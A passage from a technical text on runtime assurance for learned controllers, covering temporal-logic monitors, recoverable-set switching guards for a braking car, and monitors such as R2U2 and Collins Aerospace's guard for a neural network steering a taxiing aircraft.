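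In the heating model, the temperature a minute later is 0.86 times the current one plus 4.4 degrees if the valve is fully open, and 0.94 times the current one if it is closed. Working backward, the room must be between about 18.1 and 26.6 degrees now to be between 20 and 25 in one minute, and a minute earlier it must have been between about 16.0 and 28.3. Suppose a room has been too cold for five readings in a row. The sixth reading is the last chance to meet the obligation that opened with the first, so if the fifth is below 18.1 degrees, the monitor can report the violation a minute before the deadline.

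In the published room example, two temperature records agree until minute 13, when one leaves the feasible set and the other stays inside. In another example, a robot must visit one area within 6 seconds, and also reach a second area within 6 seconds and stay there for 2 seconds. From one starting point, the monitor reports a violation immediately because the areas are too far away. In another run, it reports one at second 4.

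Yu and colleagues give four examples with simpler rules, using a room, two robots and a spacecraft approaching another. The room has to reach its temperature range within 8 minutes and stay there from minute 10 to minute 15. The monitor detected one failure at minute 4 and another at minute 10, when a monitor without the model would still have returned "unknown". The spacecraft had 30 minutes to get close to its target, and the monitor reported after 9.5 minutes that this was no longer possible. These are single illustrative runs with an exactly known model, so they do not show how much warning time the method would gain in practice.

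Yu and colleagues note that the computation for a backward step in the preparation may grow exponentially with the number of state variables, so engineers often have to approximate the sets. A set that is too large leads to missed alarms, and one that is too small to false alarms. They recommend the smaller set for safety-critical systems. Nested rules also multiply the number of sets. By minute 13 the room's vector can have up to 8,192 different histories, though software can discard those that already break the rule. The gap rule avoids this problem because a single 0 breaks it, so only one history is still open at each sample.

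### Why "feasible" is not enough for a guard

A guard that waits for "violated" acts too late to keep the rule, because that verdict means no command can now satisfy it. Taking over can still make the outcome less severe. For example, full braking at 2.0 seconds stops the car just as it touches the obstacle.

The guard therefore has to act while the prefix is still feasible. But "feasible" only means that a good sequence of commands exists, and the learned controller may choose a different one. At 1.5 seconds the car's prefix is feasible, but the controller keeps the car at the same speed, and half a second later the prefix is violated.

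A guard that let the learned controller drive only while the prefix is satisfied would be too strict and would hardly ever let it act. At second 0 the car would need a gap of 58 metres, because it could cover 56 metres in 4 seconds of full acceleration. Yu and colleagues did not look for satisfied prefixes in two of their four examples, since most of the corresponding sets were empty.

A workable condition between these two lets the learned controller take any action for one step, provided that the fallback can handle the resulting state.

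### Safe, recoverable and trigger sets

Three nested sets make this precise. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, defines them for learned control of mobile networks, but they work equally well for a car:

- The safe set contains every state that respects the limit itself.
- The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback can bring the system back to normal without ever leaving the safe set.
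- The trigger set contains the states in which the guard leaves the learned controller alone. It lies inside the recoverable set, with a margin for what may happen before the next check.

The name "trigger set" is a little misleading, since the guard triggers when the state leaves it. For a car at speed v with a fallback that brakes at 5 m/s², the sets are as follows.

| Set | Gap needed at speed v (m) | At 10 m/s |
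|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2 | 2 m |
| Recoverable | 2 + v²/10 | 12 m |
| Trigger | 2 + (0.5v + 0.25) + (v + 1)²/10 | 19.35 m |

The last row assumes the controller accelerates at 2 m/s² for a whole half-second step. Starting at 10 m/s, the car covers 5.25 metres in that time and reaches 11 m/s, from which it needs another 12.1 metres to stop. Adding the 2 metres that must remain gives a total of 19.35 metres.

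Al-Eryani calls it a common error to confuse the recoverable set with the safe set. A car 5 metres from the obstacle at 10 m/s is still in the safe set, but no brake in this example can keep it there. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) make the same point in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* with a car one metre from a wall, which is in no danger when parked but cannot avoid a crash at high speed. To tell these situations apart, a monitor needs the current gap and either the speed or the previous gap, from which it can calculate the speed.

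### The switching rule and its proof

At each sample the guard checks every action that the learned controller could take. If any of them could break the limit during the next step, or end outside the recoverable set, the fallback acts for that step. Otherwise the learned controller acts. It follows by induction over the samples that a run starting in a recoverable state stays safe throughout.

**Start.** The state at sample 0 is recoverable by assumption.

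**Step.** Suppose the state at sample k is recoverable.

- If the learned controller acts, the guard has already checked all its possible actions. The system therefore stays safe during the step, and the state at sample k+1 is recoverable.
- If the fallback acts, the system stays safe because the state at sample k was recoverable. The state at sample k+1 is recoverable too, because the fallback only has to continue the safe run it has begun.

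In both cases the next state is recoverable, so the same argument applies at every later sample. It holds however the learned controller chooses its actions, as long as its commands stay within the range the guard has checked.

In the car example, the gap at 1.0 second is 20 metres, just above 19.35 metres, so the learned controller keeps control. Even if it had accelerated fully, half a second later the car would have been 14.75 metres from the obstacle, moving at 11 m/s, and could have stopped 2.65 metres from it. The controller instead holds its speed, so the gap at 1.5 seconds is 15 metres. The guard then switches to the fallback, and the car stops 5 metres from the obstacle if the fallback keeps control until then.

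The calculation at 1.0 second would also cover a lost reading at 1.5 seconds. The guard would have no current reading of the gap, but the earlier calculation would have shown that braking still works from the worst state the car could have reached.

More frequent checks make the guard less cautious. With a step of 0.1 seconds, the car needs only about 13.4 metres at 10 m/s. The guard would switch at 1.7 seconds, and the car would stop 3 metres from the obstacle.

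The guard can also check the action the controller has proposed instead of the worst one it could take. Suppose the controller proposes braking at 3 m/s² when the gap is 15 metres. Half a second later the car would be moving at 8.5 m/s, 10.4 metres from the obstacle. It needs at least 9.2 metres at that speed, so the guard could allow the action. The proof still holds because only the chosen action has to lead to a recoverable state.

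Cano and colleagues use this kind of check in what they call a shield. They treat control as a game in which the controller picks an action and the environment then picks a disturbance. The winning region contains the states from which some strategy stays safe against every disturbance, and the shield blocks only actions that could lead out of it. This region can be larger than the recoverable set of a particular fallback, because it allows for the best available strategy. The region is computed in advance, so the shield only has to look up the result. For a simulated car on a grid of about 470 by 120 positions, with limits on speed, acceleration and two further derivatives, the fastest of three methods took 19 seconds to compute the region on a laptop. With a larger grid and a higher top speed, all three exceeded the 60-second limit.

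### What the proof takes for granted

The conclusion depends on several assumptions, and each can fail in the car example:

- The run starts in a recoverable state. If somebody turns the guard on at 2.0 seconds, it cannot keep the 2-metre gap.
- The guard knows the state, or at least how wrong its readings can be. If the gap sensor can be off by half a metre, the reading at 10 m/s must be at least 19.85 metres.
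- The model covers everything that can happen within a step. An obstacle that starts rolling towards the car is not in this model.
- The fallback performs as promised. On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s², the car needs almost 17 metres to stop. After the switch at 15 metres, it would hit the obstacle at about 3 m/s.
- The switch is immediate. If the brakes respond half a second late, the car begins to slow down at 10 metres and stops only when it touches the obstacle.

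Engineers can account for some of these risks in the calculation, for instance by adding the delay to the step or by assuming weaker brakes, but the switch then happens earlier. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) states two of the assumptions explicitly. Its guarantee requires an instant switch, and engineers must verify in advance that every state in which a switch can happen lies in the fallback's safe domain. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026), which optimises the moment of switching, adds the related condition that once the running controller has left the certified region, a later return does not count as a valid moment to switch.

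*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard it is to get the recoverable set right. A delivery robot drives on a pavement and has to stay within 1 metre of its path. A learned controller steers it, and a simple path-following algorithm is the fallback. The team ran about 1.19 million simulations of the fallback. When the robot started in a state they counted as recoverable, it never strayed more than 0.681 metres from the path. Since the robot can move 5 centimetres between checks, they lowered the switching limit by that much, to 0.631 metres.

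On a simulated track with sharp corners, the guarded robot strayed up to 0.708 metres with the fully trained controller and 0.936 metres with one the team had deliberately undertrained. Both values exceed 0.681 metres, and Jäger and colleagues attribute the larger one to sharp turns that their analysis had not covered. The robot still stayed within 1 metre, whereas without the guard the two controllers strayed 1.375 and 2.753 metres. But in these runs the robot had left the region for which the team had evidence, so safety depended on the spare distance between 0.681 metres and 1 metre.

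The induction allows the fallback to return control as soon as the state is back in the trigger set. The braking car gets there at 3.0 seconds, while still rolling at 2.5 m/s. If the controller then accelerates, it could force another takeover. Jäger and colleagues prevent this with a dwell time. Their fallback keeps control for at least 12.45 seconds, the longest it had needed in simulation to get the robot back on its path. On the track with sharp corners, this lowered the trained controller's average speed from 0.73 to 0.49 m/s, the same as the fallback's average on its own.

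### How far ahead the guard has to look

A guard can predict one step of the learned controller followed by the fallback, and check the rule throughout the prediction, instead of working with sets. The prediction has to end at some point, but ending it too early is dangerous.

Suppose the rule covers only the next second, G[0,1](gap ≥ 2), and the car is 11 metres from the obstacle at 10 m/s. Under full braking the car travels 7.5 metres in that second, which leaves a gap of 3.5 metres, so the rule is feasible. But the car is still moving at 5 m/s and will stop only 1 metre from the obstacle. The monitor detects the violation half a second into the braking, when the gap is 6.6 metres, the speed is 7.5 m/s, and the rule is already violated for the next 1-second window. So even the best possible action can take the car from a feasible state to a violated one.

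The original rule has the same weakness towards the end of its window, because at second 3 it covers only one more second. Evaluating the rule afresh from every sample, as described earlier, removes this weakness. A four-second window is then long enough for any speed up to 20 m/s, because the car takes 4 seconds to stop from that speed. At 30 m/s the window is too short. With a gap of 85 metres the rule is feasible, because the braking car covers 80 metres in 4 seconds, but the car is then still moving at 10 m/s and needs 10 metres to stop, with only 5 left.

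One remedy is a longer window, and another is a condition on how the prediction ends. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) points out that a prediction over a fixed time certifies only that period, so the guard may find no acceptable action later. It therefore uses backup manoeuvres, such as braking, that end in a terminal invariant set, which is a set of states that the fallback never leaves. In the car example, these are the states where the car is standing still at least 2 metres from the obstacle. If the prediction reaches this set without breaking the rule, looking further ahead adds nothing, at least while the obstacle stays where it is.

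### When stopping breaks another rule

Standing still satisfies the gap rule forever. If the car must also reach its destination within 10 minutes, written F[0,600](arrived), standing still will break that second rule, but a guard that checks only the gap would count the run as a success.

A further problem is that a guard may never enforce a rule about progress if the rule has no deadline. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two states, 0 and 1, that can move to either at every step. The rule is to reach state 1 eventually. A controller that always stays in 0 never does so, yet the rule remains feasible at every step because state 1 is always one move away. A guard that only blocks actions after which the rule is infeasible would therefore never intervene. With a deadline, the guard has to intervene at the last step from which the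 controller can still arrive on time.

Their own guard tests each proposed action against the whole rule, including its tasks, and substitutes the best available action if the proposed one would make the rule impossible to fulfil. They prove that this fulfils the rule if it was achievable at the start and either contains no "until" or "eventually" or sets a time limit on each one.

So and colleagues compared this guard with one that checks only safety. In a simulated grid world, two agents had to fetch equipment and a key, reach a worksite within 60 steps, and stay exactly two squares apart. They blocked each other and never finished under the safety-only guard, but completed the task under the full guard, even when one agent's controller directed it only to get coffee. In a similar test with a small drone, only the flight under the full guard satisfied the rule. Some tasks in both tests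 had no time limit, so the proof does not cover them and the only evidence for them is the runs themselves.

Stopping can even be dangerous. A car that brakes on a level crossing keeps its distance from the car ahead but waits on the tracks. A suitable rule would require a car to leave the crossing within 10 seconds, which is again an "eventually" rule.

For this reason, the fallback needs its own specification. For the car, it could require the fallback to stop the car within 4 seconds, keep a gap of at least 2 metres and never come to rest on a crossing. Engineers then have to compute the recoverable set for all these conditions together. A car that could only stop on the tracks would be outside this set, so the guard would have to act before the car reached that state. The specification should also state which goals the fallback gives up, such as arriving on time.

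If the fallback also has to finish tasks, whether it can succeed depends on which tasks are done and how much time remains, as well as on the car's physical state. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) therefore defines the region in which the fallback can meet its specification as a set of pairs of system state and monitor state. The method also lets the main controller leave this region if it can show beforehand that doing so is safe.

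Several fallbacks can cover more situations than one. A car could have one that stops and another that clears the crossing first. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a guard with several fallbacks that can also hand control to one another. The guard prepares information about each fallback in advance, then builds the safe regions during the run for the current situation. Building them took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. An immediate switch depends on the worst case, which is almost 150 times the average but still fits within the 50-millisecond control period.

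### A guard for a whole driving mission

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, built a guard that checks both safety and progress. In a highway simulator, a car has to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach its goal before its fuel budget runs out. Tsai and Hariri inserted faults into the high-level commands, such as a route that skips a checkpoint. The guard predicts several steps ahead under each command and rejects the command if the car would become unsafe or could no longer complete the mission. A fallback then keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

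Each method was tested on 108 missions with such faults. Without a guard, 44 per cent succeeded. A Simplex guard that checked only driving safety also achieved 44 per cent and detected none of the mission faults, since a car can skip a checkpoint while driving safely. The mission-level guard raised success to 73 per cent and cut the rate of restricted-area violations from 31 to 15 per cent. In a smaller test with 36 missions per method, a neural network chose the commands. Without a guard, it succeeded in 28 per cent of missions, compared with 25 per cent with a guard for driving safety only and 75 per cent with the mission-level guard.

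The length of the prediction made a considerable difference:

| Steps predicted | Missions completed | Fallback activations per mission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 16.8 |
| 2 | 54% | 15.4 |
| 4 | 72% | 5.2 |
| 6 | 73% | 5.5 |
| 8 | 73% | 5.5 |

When predicting only one or two steps ahead, the guard intervened about three times as often, yet fewer missions were completed because it detected many problems too late for the fallback to do much about them. Predicting more than four steps ahead brought hardly any further gain. On missions without faults, the guard wrongly rejected between 1 and 11 per cent of feasible commands, with no clear trend as the prediction got longer.

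Tsai and Hariri also examined 30 missions that failed despite the guard. The fallback took over in all of them, and 24 involved a driving-safety failure. They mainly blame the weak fallback, although in 9 of the 30 the guard detected the mission fault late or not at all. Another possible explanation is the switching rule. The guard predicts where the proposed command would lead but never checks whether the fallback could keep the car safe from there. It can therefore accept commands until the car is outside the recoverable set, and the induction proof does not apply to this guard.

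## Guards around a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft

The main rule for a taxiing aircraft is to stay close to the runway's centre line, and a guard needs the aircraft's position to check this. In Autonomous Centerline Tracking, a system that guides unmanned aircraft along a runway, most of the position information comes from the same neural network that the guard has to check.

Cameras on the wings film the runway, and the network estimates two numbers from each image:

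- The cross-track error is the aircraft's distance from the centre line.
- The heading error is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the line.

A simple proportional controller uses these numbers to steer the aircraft towards the line, while another controller keeps the speed low and constant. The network has no memory, so it processes each image separately. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) presented a guard for this system and studied the system in the X-Plane flight simulator. The avionics company Collins Aerospace and its partners built a different guard for a similar network on a Boeing test platform.

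### What the aviation standard requires

Aviation authorities expect developers to show that flight software meets its requirements and does nothing else. Cofer (2020) notes in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that this approach fails for a neural network, because nobody can trace its code back to a requirement. Both guards therefore build on ASTM F3269, a standard for checking a component during operation instead of proving it correct beforehand.

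ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), the current edition of F3269, uses the term "complex function" for any hardware or software that has not gone through accepted aviation design processes. An input manager checks the incoming data, a safety monitor checks for misbehaviour, and a switch hands control to a recovery function when needed. This is the Simplex architecture, with the recovery function as the fallback. The standard mainly addresses unmanned aircraft, though it also allows a person to act as the complex function or the recovery function.

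According to *ASTM F3269*, an article by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues about the revision of the standard, the monitor, switch and recovery function must all reach the assurance level that the complex function's task requires. Every operating point of the complex function must also have a monitor that can detect misbehaviour there and a recovery function that can keep the system safe. If either is missing, engineers have to develop it or forbid operation at that point. The condition on the recovery function resembles the recoverable set from the previous section, but the standard leaves the applicant to work out how to meet it.

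ASTM also recommends minimizing nuisance triggers, which are unnecessary interventions. On a runway, they could leave a stopped aircraft blocking others.

### Mission-time logic and its paired observers

The safety monitor of He and colleagues is R2U2, the "Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit". Its rules use mission-time linear temporal logic (MLTL), which gives every temporal operator of LTL a start and an end, both in whole time steps. The earlier request rule, G[0,10] (request implies F[0,3] grant), already has this form. The logic works only with true and false, so R2U2 first filters the signals and compares them with thresholds. *Formalizing MLTL Formula Progression in Isabelle/HOL* (Kosaian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that NASA's Lunar Gateway team chose this logic to formalise its requirements, and that NASA also used it to detect faults in the knee of Robonaut2, a robot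 on the International Space Station.

Kosaian and colleagues define the logic for finite traces, so it has the same weakness on a prefix as the two-valued monitors described earlier. For example, if only two steps have been recorded and p held at both, G[0,3] p is already false, because p counts as false at the two missing steps.

R2U2 avoids this problem with a pair of observers for each future-time rule, a design that goes back to Reinbacher, Rozier and Schumann (2014), in *Temporal-Logic Based Runtime Observer Pairs for System Health Management of Real-Time Systems*. Rozier and Schumann (2017), in *R2U2*, describe how they work:

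- The synchronous observer reports true, false or maybe at every step. "Maybe" is its word for the unknown verdict.
- The asynchronous observer reports only true or false, together with the step to which the verdict applies. It waits until the evidence is complete, then answers within one time step.

The table shows both for an example rule: if the heading error is above 10°, it must fall to 8° or less within 3 seconds.

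| Second | Heading error | Synchronous observer | Asynchronous observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5° | true | true for second 0 |
| 1 to 3 | 12° | maybe | no output |
| 4 | 7° | true | true for seconds 1 to 4 |
| 5 to 7 | 12° | maybe | no output |
| 8 | 12° | maybe | false for second 5 |

At second 8 the observers give different verdicts because they evaluate different windows. The asynchronous observer reports a violation for the window that began at second 5, whose deadline has passed. The synchronous observer returns "maybe" for the window that begins at second 8, which is still open. A guard that read only the synchronous observer would miss the violation, so the guard has to act on the asynchronous one.

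The synchronous observer is still useful because it shows that the monitor is working. The asynchronous observer is silent from second 5 to second 7, as a crashed monitor would be. The synchronous observer keeps outputting "maybe" during that time, which rules out a crash. This provides the outside check on the monitor that was needed in the pendulum example, provided that the switch detects when the output stops.

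He and colleagues have the switch react when R2U2 detects a violation. A "maybe" verdict therefore leaves the network in control, so the guard fails open while a deadline is pending.

### Memory, timing and hardware

Bounded intervals also keep a monitor's memory use constant, however long the aircraft taxis. Hebballi, Poptani and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL*, describe a common software method that keeps a table with one column for each operator in the rule and one row for each step of its horizon. They add one step per operator to the horizon because results take time to pass through the monitor. The rule in the table above has two operators and a horizon of 5 steps, so it needs 10 cells. With a limit of 9 seconds and ten samples a second, it would need 184.

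Their own design uses queues instead, in which every cell contains true, false or maybe. For "eventually within 3 steps", it works as follows:

1. At every step, the monitor adds a new "maybe" to the queue.
2. If the condition holds at that step, every "maybe" from the last four steps, including the new one, becomes true.
3. If the condition does not hold, only the "maybe" that has already waited 3 steps changes, and it becomes false.
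4. The oldest cell leaves the queue as a final verdict.

In the heading example, the 7° reading at second 4 settles the four open cells at once. The 12° reading at second 8 settles only the cell from second 5.

R2U2 runs in software or on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The hardware version represents each rule as circuits that work in parallel. Engineers can load new rules as a binary file without redesigning the circuit, so an aircraft can use different rules for take-off, approach and landing. Reinbacher, Függer and Brauer (2013), in *Runtime verification of embedded real-time systems*, had already developed reconfigurable hardware blocks for rules about the past.

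Separate hardware also keeps the monitor from slowing down the flight software. On the Swift, an unmanned aircraft already certified for flight, R2U2 could only read from the data bus. A guard needs one more connection to carry the monitor's verdict to the switch.

Hebballi and colleagues argue that FPGAs are too slow to check every instruction of a modern processor, and that the data connection between the two is too narrow. They designed a fixed circuit that engineers can program with any rule that has up to 16 operators, 16 basic conditions, and time bounds of up to 256 steps each. By their estimate, it occupies 0.55 square millimetres and can process 1.25 billion observations a second.

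Taxiing requires far less speed than that, since R2U2 typically runs at one or ten steps a second. The limit on time bounds matters more, because one of the taxi rules requires the aircraft to be near the end of the runway between 4 and 5 minutes after the start. At one step a second, the upper bound is 300 steps, so an engineer would have to split the rule into two nested "eventually" operators. Computing time adds little to the guard's delay at this pace, and most of the delay comes from the deadlines in the rules.

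### Two networks and a fallback

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) extends the guard with a second network. If the active network stops meeting the requirements, R2U2 checks whether the other one can take over. The switch selects the assured fallback only if neither network is suitable. The 2022 paper suggests several options for the fallback, ranging from simple dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and direction, to stopping the aircraft and contacting a remote operator.

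The second network does not meet the standard's definition of a recovery function, because it is also unverified. He and Schumann argue that R2U2 provides the missing assurance by confirming that the network performs safely in the current situation. However, the rules for this check come from simulations of where each network does well, so the assurance is statistical and limited to the simulated conditions. Both networks also depend on the camera image.

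Network 1 is slightly biased when the aircraft is left of the centre line, and network 2 makes large errors when the aircraft is far to the right. The requirements therefore specify network 1 beyond a certain distance to the right and network 2 anywhere on the left. Neither rule requires a change in the strip between, which serves the same purpose as the gap between the pendulum guard's two thresholds.

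A third rule conflicts with the rule for the left side. It forbids network 2 when the aircraft is on the left but has been moving back towards the line for some time, while the left-side rule still requires network 2. Because He and Schumann tolerate short violations of all their requirements, the conflict may go unnoticed if the aircraft returns quickly. During a slow return, whichever network is active violates one of the two rules.

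They also include a rule against "bouncing" between components, RTA-01. The description states that a switch between components i and j must not happen too often. The formula is

not (H[J] S(i,j) or H[J] S(j,i))

where H[J] means "at every step of the last interval J". If S(i,j) marks the moment of a switch from i to j, this formula cannot detect bouncing. It is violated only if the same switch happens at every step, which is impossible because the system has to switch back in between. A formula that fits the description would forbid a switch from j to i for a set time after a switch from i to j. This resembles the dwell time that Jäger and colleagues used for their delivery robot.

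A limit on switching should delay a return to a network, but never a switch to the assured fallback. Otherwise, if network 2 fails two seconds after taking over, the guard would have to keep using it because the last switch was too recent.

He and Schumann also propose a soft switch that phases one component out, since a sudden change in steering could damage the aircraft. The failing component keeps some influence during the transition, so a safety calculation has to include that time in the switching delay. They leave further work on harmful transients for later.

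### What the simulator runs showed

Many of the limits in these rules come from simulations that He and colleagues ran with SYSAI, their statistical analysis tool. SYSAI builds a model of where the system succeeds and fails, then chooses further runs near the boundary between the two. This saves time, because each simulated trip down the runway takes about three minutes.

In one experiment, the aircraft started from various positions and headings, and a run succeeded if the cross-track error stayed below a limit throughout. Almost no runs succeeded with a limit of 30 feet (about 9 metres), around half did with 40 feet, and all did with 50 feet. A generous limit makes the network look reliable, but He and colleagues warn that it might allow the aircraft to leave the runway. With the 40-foot limit, runs that started on the left succeeded much more often than those that started on the right.

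He and colleagues also found that, with the 40-foot limit, the success rate was satisfactory only from about 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. Images taken earlier in the day were too dark for the network, and in the afternoon the aircraft's own shadow appeared on the runway. The 2024 requirements allow operation from 9 a.m. to 2:30 p.m., although He and Schumann report in the same paper that performance drops after 2 p.m.

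A simple time limit also causes a problem for trips that start shortly before it. If a three-minute trip starts at 2:28 p.m., the aircraft breaks the rule while it is still on the runway, and the guard has to intervene there. It would be better to check before the trip starts whether enough time is left to finish it.

In another experiment, a black square in the image represented dirt or an insect on the lens. The square made no difference in many places, so a monitor that stopped the aircraft for any spot of a certain size would cause many false alarms. The square was risky near the horizon and close to the front wheel. He and colleagues suspect that the network uses the area near the wheel to find the centre line.

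The monitor for this fault first uses conventional software to find the blocked parts of the image and compare them with the map of sensitive areas. It then calculates a weighted risk value and compares this with a threshold. Finally, temporal rules check that the problem persists and has no other explanation, such as darkness. The 2024 version adds a map for network 2, which performs worse overall but is less sensitive to dirt. If dirt appears in an area critical for network 1, the guard switches to network 2.

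These experiments show where the networks fail, which is valuable for writing rules, but they do not measure how well the complete guard works. Neither paper reports how often the guard switched, how many alarms were false, or whether the aircraft stayed on the runway after a switch.

### A heading rule that fails at nine degrees

He and colleagues give the following rule as an example of a temporal property:

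G((|heading error| > 10°) U[0,9 s] (|heading error| ≤ 8°))

According to the paper, the formula raises an alarm if a large heading error persists for more than 10 seconds. It actually requires that, at every moment, the error fall to 8° or less within 9 seconds and stay above 10° until then.

Any error above 8° and up to 10° violates the rule immediately. At 9°, for example, the error is not yet 8° or less, so the first part of the "until" has to hold now, but that part requires an error above 10°.

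Correcting a larger error causes the same problem. In continuous time, an aircraft that turns from 12° to 7° has to pass through the forbidden band, as does any other such correction, so the formula is equivalent to "the heading error never exceeds 8°". With sampled data, a correction can satisfy the formula only if the error jumps from above 10° to 8° or less between two samples.

There are two natural ways to repair the rule. One replaces "until" with "implies" and "eventually":

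G(|heading error| > 10° implies F[0,9 s] (|heading error| ≤ 8°))

The other raises an alarm if the error has been above 10° throughout the last 9 seconds. He and colleagues use this pattern elsewhere in the same paper for a rule that tolerates outliers shorter than 2 seconds, and the 2024 requirements use it for the heading error. The table compares the three versions on invented data with one sample per second.

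| Heading error | Printed rule | Repair with "eventually" | Repair about the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| steady 9° | alarm at second 0 | no alarm | no alarm |
| 12°, 11°, 10°, 9°, 8°, then 7° | alarm at second 2 | no alarm | no alarm |
| steady 12° | alarm at second 9 | alarm at second 9 | alarm at second 9 |
| 12°, but 9.5° at second 5 | alarm at second 5 | alarm at second 9 | alarm at second 15 |

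The repairs differ in the last row. Under the rule about the past, a single reading below 10° restarts the clock, so an aircraft that swings back and forth around 10° might never trigger the rule. The version with "eventually" keeps counting down until the error falls to 8°. The choice between them depends on whether such swings are dangerous.

The steady 9° error shows how a mistake in a specification can cause a false alarm. The sensor works, the monitor evaluates the formula correctly, and its "false" verdict is final. If this rule controlled the switch, the fallback would take over from a network that was satisfying the intended rule. Methods for handling unknown verdicts would not help, because the monitor has already reached a definite one.

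Engineers can find such mistakes by testing a rule on a few short traces before using it. Kosaian and colleagues mention WEST, a tool that displays traces satisfying or violating a mission-time formula. Engineers would easily have spotted a 9° error among the violations.

Even the repaired rules depend on the heading error that the network reports. If the network keeps reporting 0° while the aircraft turns towards the edge of the runway, both rules are still satisfied. R2U2 also receives the aircraft's speed along the runway from the navigation system, but this is a weak check on heading, because an aircraft 10° off course still has more than 98 per cent of its speed along the runway. Collins Aerospace addressed this weakness by giving its guard other ways to measure the aircraft's position.

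### GPS, vision and inertial monitors

The Collins Aerospace guard has two goals. It must keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway, and it should avoid stopping there unnecessarily. Cofer describes three monitors that estimate the cross-track error without using the neural network:

- The GPS monitor adds up the velocities from the satellite receiver to track the position. The guard normally prefers its estimate.
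- The vision monitor finds the centre line in the camera image with conventional edge and pattern detection. The guard uses it if GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and also to correct the GPS monitor's position.
- The inertial monitor calculates the position from measured accelerations. It starts from the last good estimate of the other two and takes over if both are unavailable.

A selector continually chooses the monitor with the highest confidence. This lets the guard keep working when one source fails, whereas a guard with only one monitor would have to stop the aircraft or let it continue unmonitored. Software generated both the selector and a proof that it is correct from a formal specification. However, the proof covers only the choice between monitors. If the GPS monitor underestimates its error, the selector will follow its specification and still choose a monitor that reports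 the wrong position. The vision monitor and the network both rely on a camera, so glare or dirt could affect both at once.

Cofer's more basic objection is that the monitors and the fallback might be no easier to verify than the network. A related question is why the aircraft needs a network at all if the GPS monitor already tracks its position. One answer is that a guard needs less precision, since it only has to detect that the aircraft is approaching the edge, and a guard that falls back on braking doesn't have to steer well.

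### NORMAL, SLOW and HALT

A contingency manager turns the selected estimate into one of three commands. NORMAL leaves the network in charge, SLOW reduces the speed, and HALT stops the aircraft. The manager accounts for where the aircraft would come to rest, so the guard can act before the aircraft crosses the limit.

The guard uses SLOW when the verdict is still unknown. This can happen because the monitors give an estimate with an error range, and the limit may lie within that range. According to Cofer, a lower speed shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate and the monitor time to reach a more certain verdict. The aircraft can then return to NORMAL without having stopped.

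An example shows how much time this can gain. Suppose the aircraft is taxiing at 5 m/s, heading 10° away from the centre line, and can brake at 1 m/s². It must stay within 10 metres of the line. The monitor estimates that it is 5 metres from the line, with an error of up to 1 metre, so it could be as far as 6 metres away.

| | Continue at 5 m/s | SLOW to 2.5 m/s now |
|---|---|---|
| Distance needed to stop | 12.5 m | 3.1 m after slowing |
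| Sideways movement while stopping | 2.2 m | 0.5 m after slowing |
| Latest moment for HALT | after 2.1 s | after 6.7 s |

SLOW gives the monitor more than three times as long to reach a definite verdict, but the guard has to issue it early. Slowing down and then stopping takes as much distance as stopping at once with the same brakes, so SLOW doesn't help if the guard waits until the last moment when HALT would still work.

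The extra time also helps only if the estimate improves. It may improve if the vision monitor is about to find the line again, but not if only the inertial monitor is left, because its errors accumulate. A constant error of 0.05 m/s² in measured acceleration shifts the estimated position by about 0.1 metres after 2.1 seconds and 1.1 metres after 6.7 seconds. With only the inertial monitor left, waiting uses up much of the room that SLOW was supposed to preserve, and an early HALT may be better.

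The guard uses a fourth monitor for the return to NORMAL, which checks whether the current image resembles the network's training data. If it does, the network may recover from a temporary SLOW or HALT. This check addresses a likely cause of the failure, whereas a dwell time only makes the guard wait. Borderline images could still cause repeated switching, and a familiar image does not guarantee a correct estimate. Nagarajan and colleagues also warn that a design that returns control to the complex function has to prevent chattering, which is rapid switching between that function and its backup.

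### Tests with badly trained networks

To test the guard, the Collins team deliberately used poorly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and steered at 4 p.m., and another was trained only on afternoon images and steered at noon. Cofer reports that the monitor intervened to maintain safety in both cases. In the noon test, the guard issued SLOW and HALT commands based on the predicted cross-track error.

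This is a sensible way to produce failures because the errors come from the network itself and resemble those He and colleagues found at different times of day. It also supports the design's main idea, since the GPS and inertial monitors do not depend on lighting. However, the evidence is a demonstration with severe failures. A network that is slightly wrong for a long time would be a harder test, especially without GPS.

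Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing has since moved from simulation to demonstrations with a Cessna Caravan at NASA's Ames Research Center. The demonstrations were part of a project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency on requirements for safety-related AI. Another approach is to repair the network before a guard is needed. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* uses a toolkit on Boeing's experimental system to search for failures, help engineers find their causes and retrain the network.

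Cofer does not report how many test runs the guard had, its rates of missed and false alarms, or the delay between a network error and the guard's command. He also does not report how often SLOW resolved the uncertainty and how often HALT followed anyway, so readers cannot tell whether SLOW prevents many unnecessary stops or mostly postpones them.

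## Statistical prediction for neural driving controllers

The Collins Aerospace guard could measure the aircraft's position without the neural network, but a guard that needs to know where a vehicle will be in five seconds has to predict it. For the braking car, an exact model made that prediction. Engineers rarely have such a model when a neural network drives the car, because the model would have to predict the network's behaviour as well as the car's. They can instead record many runs and train a second network to predict how a run will continue.

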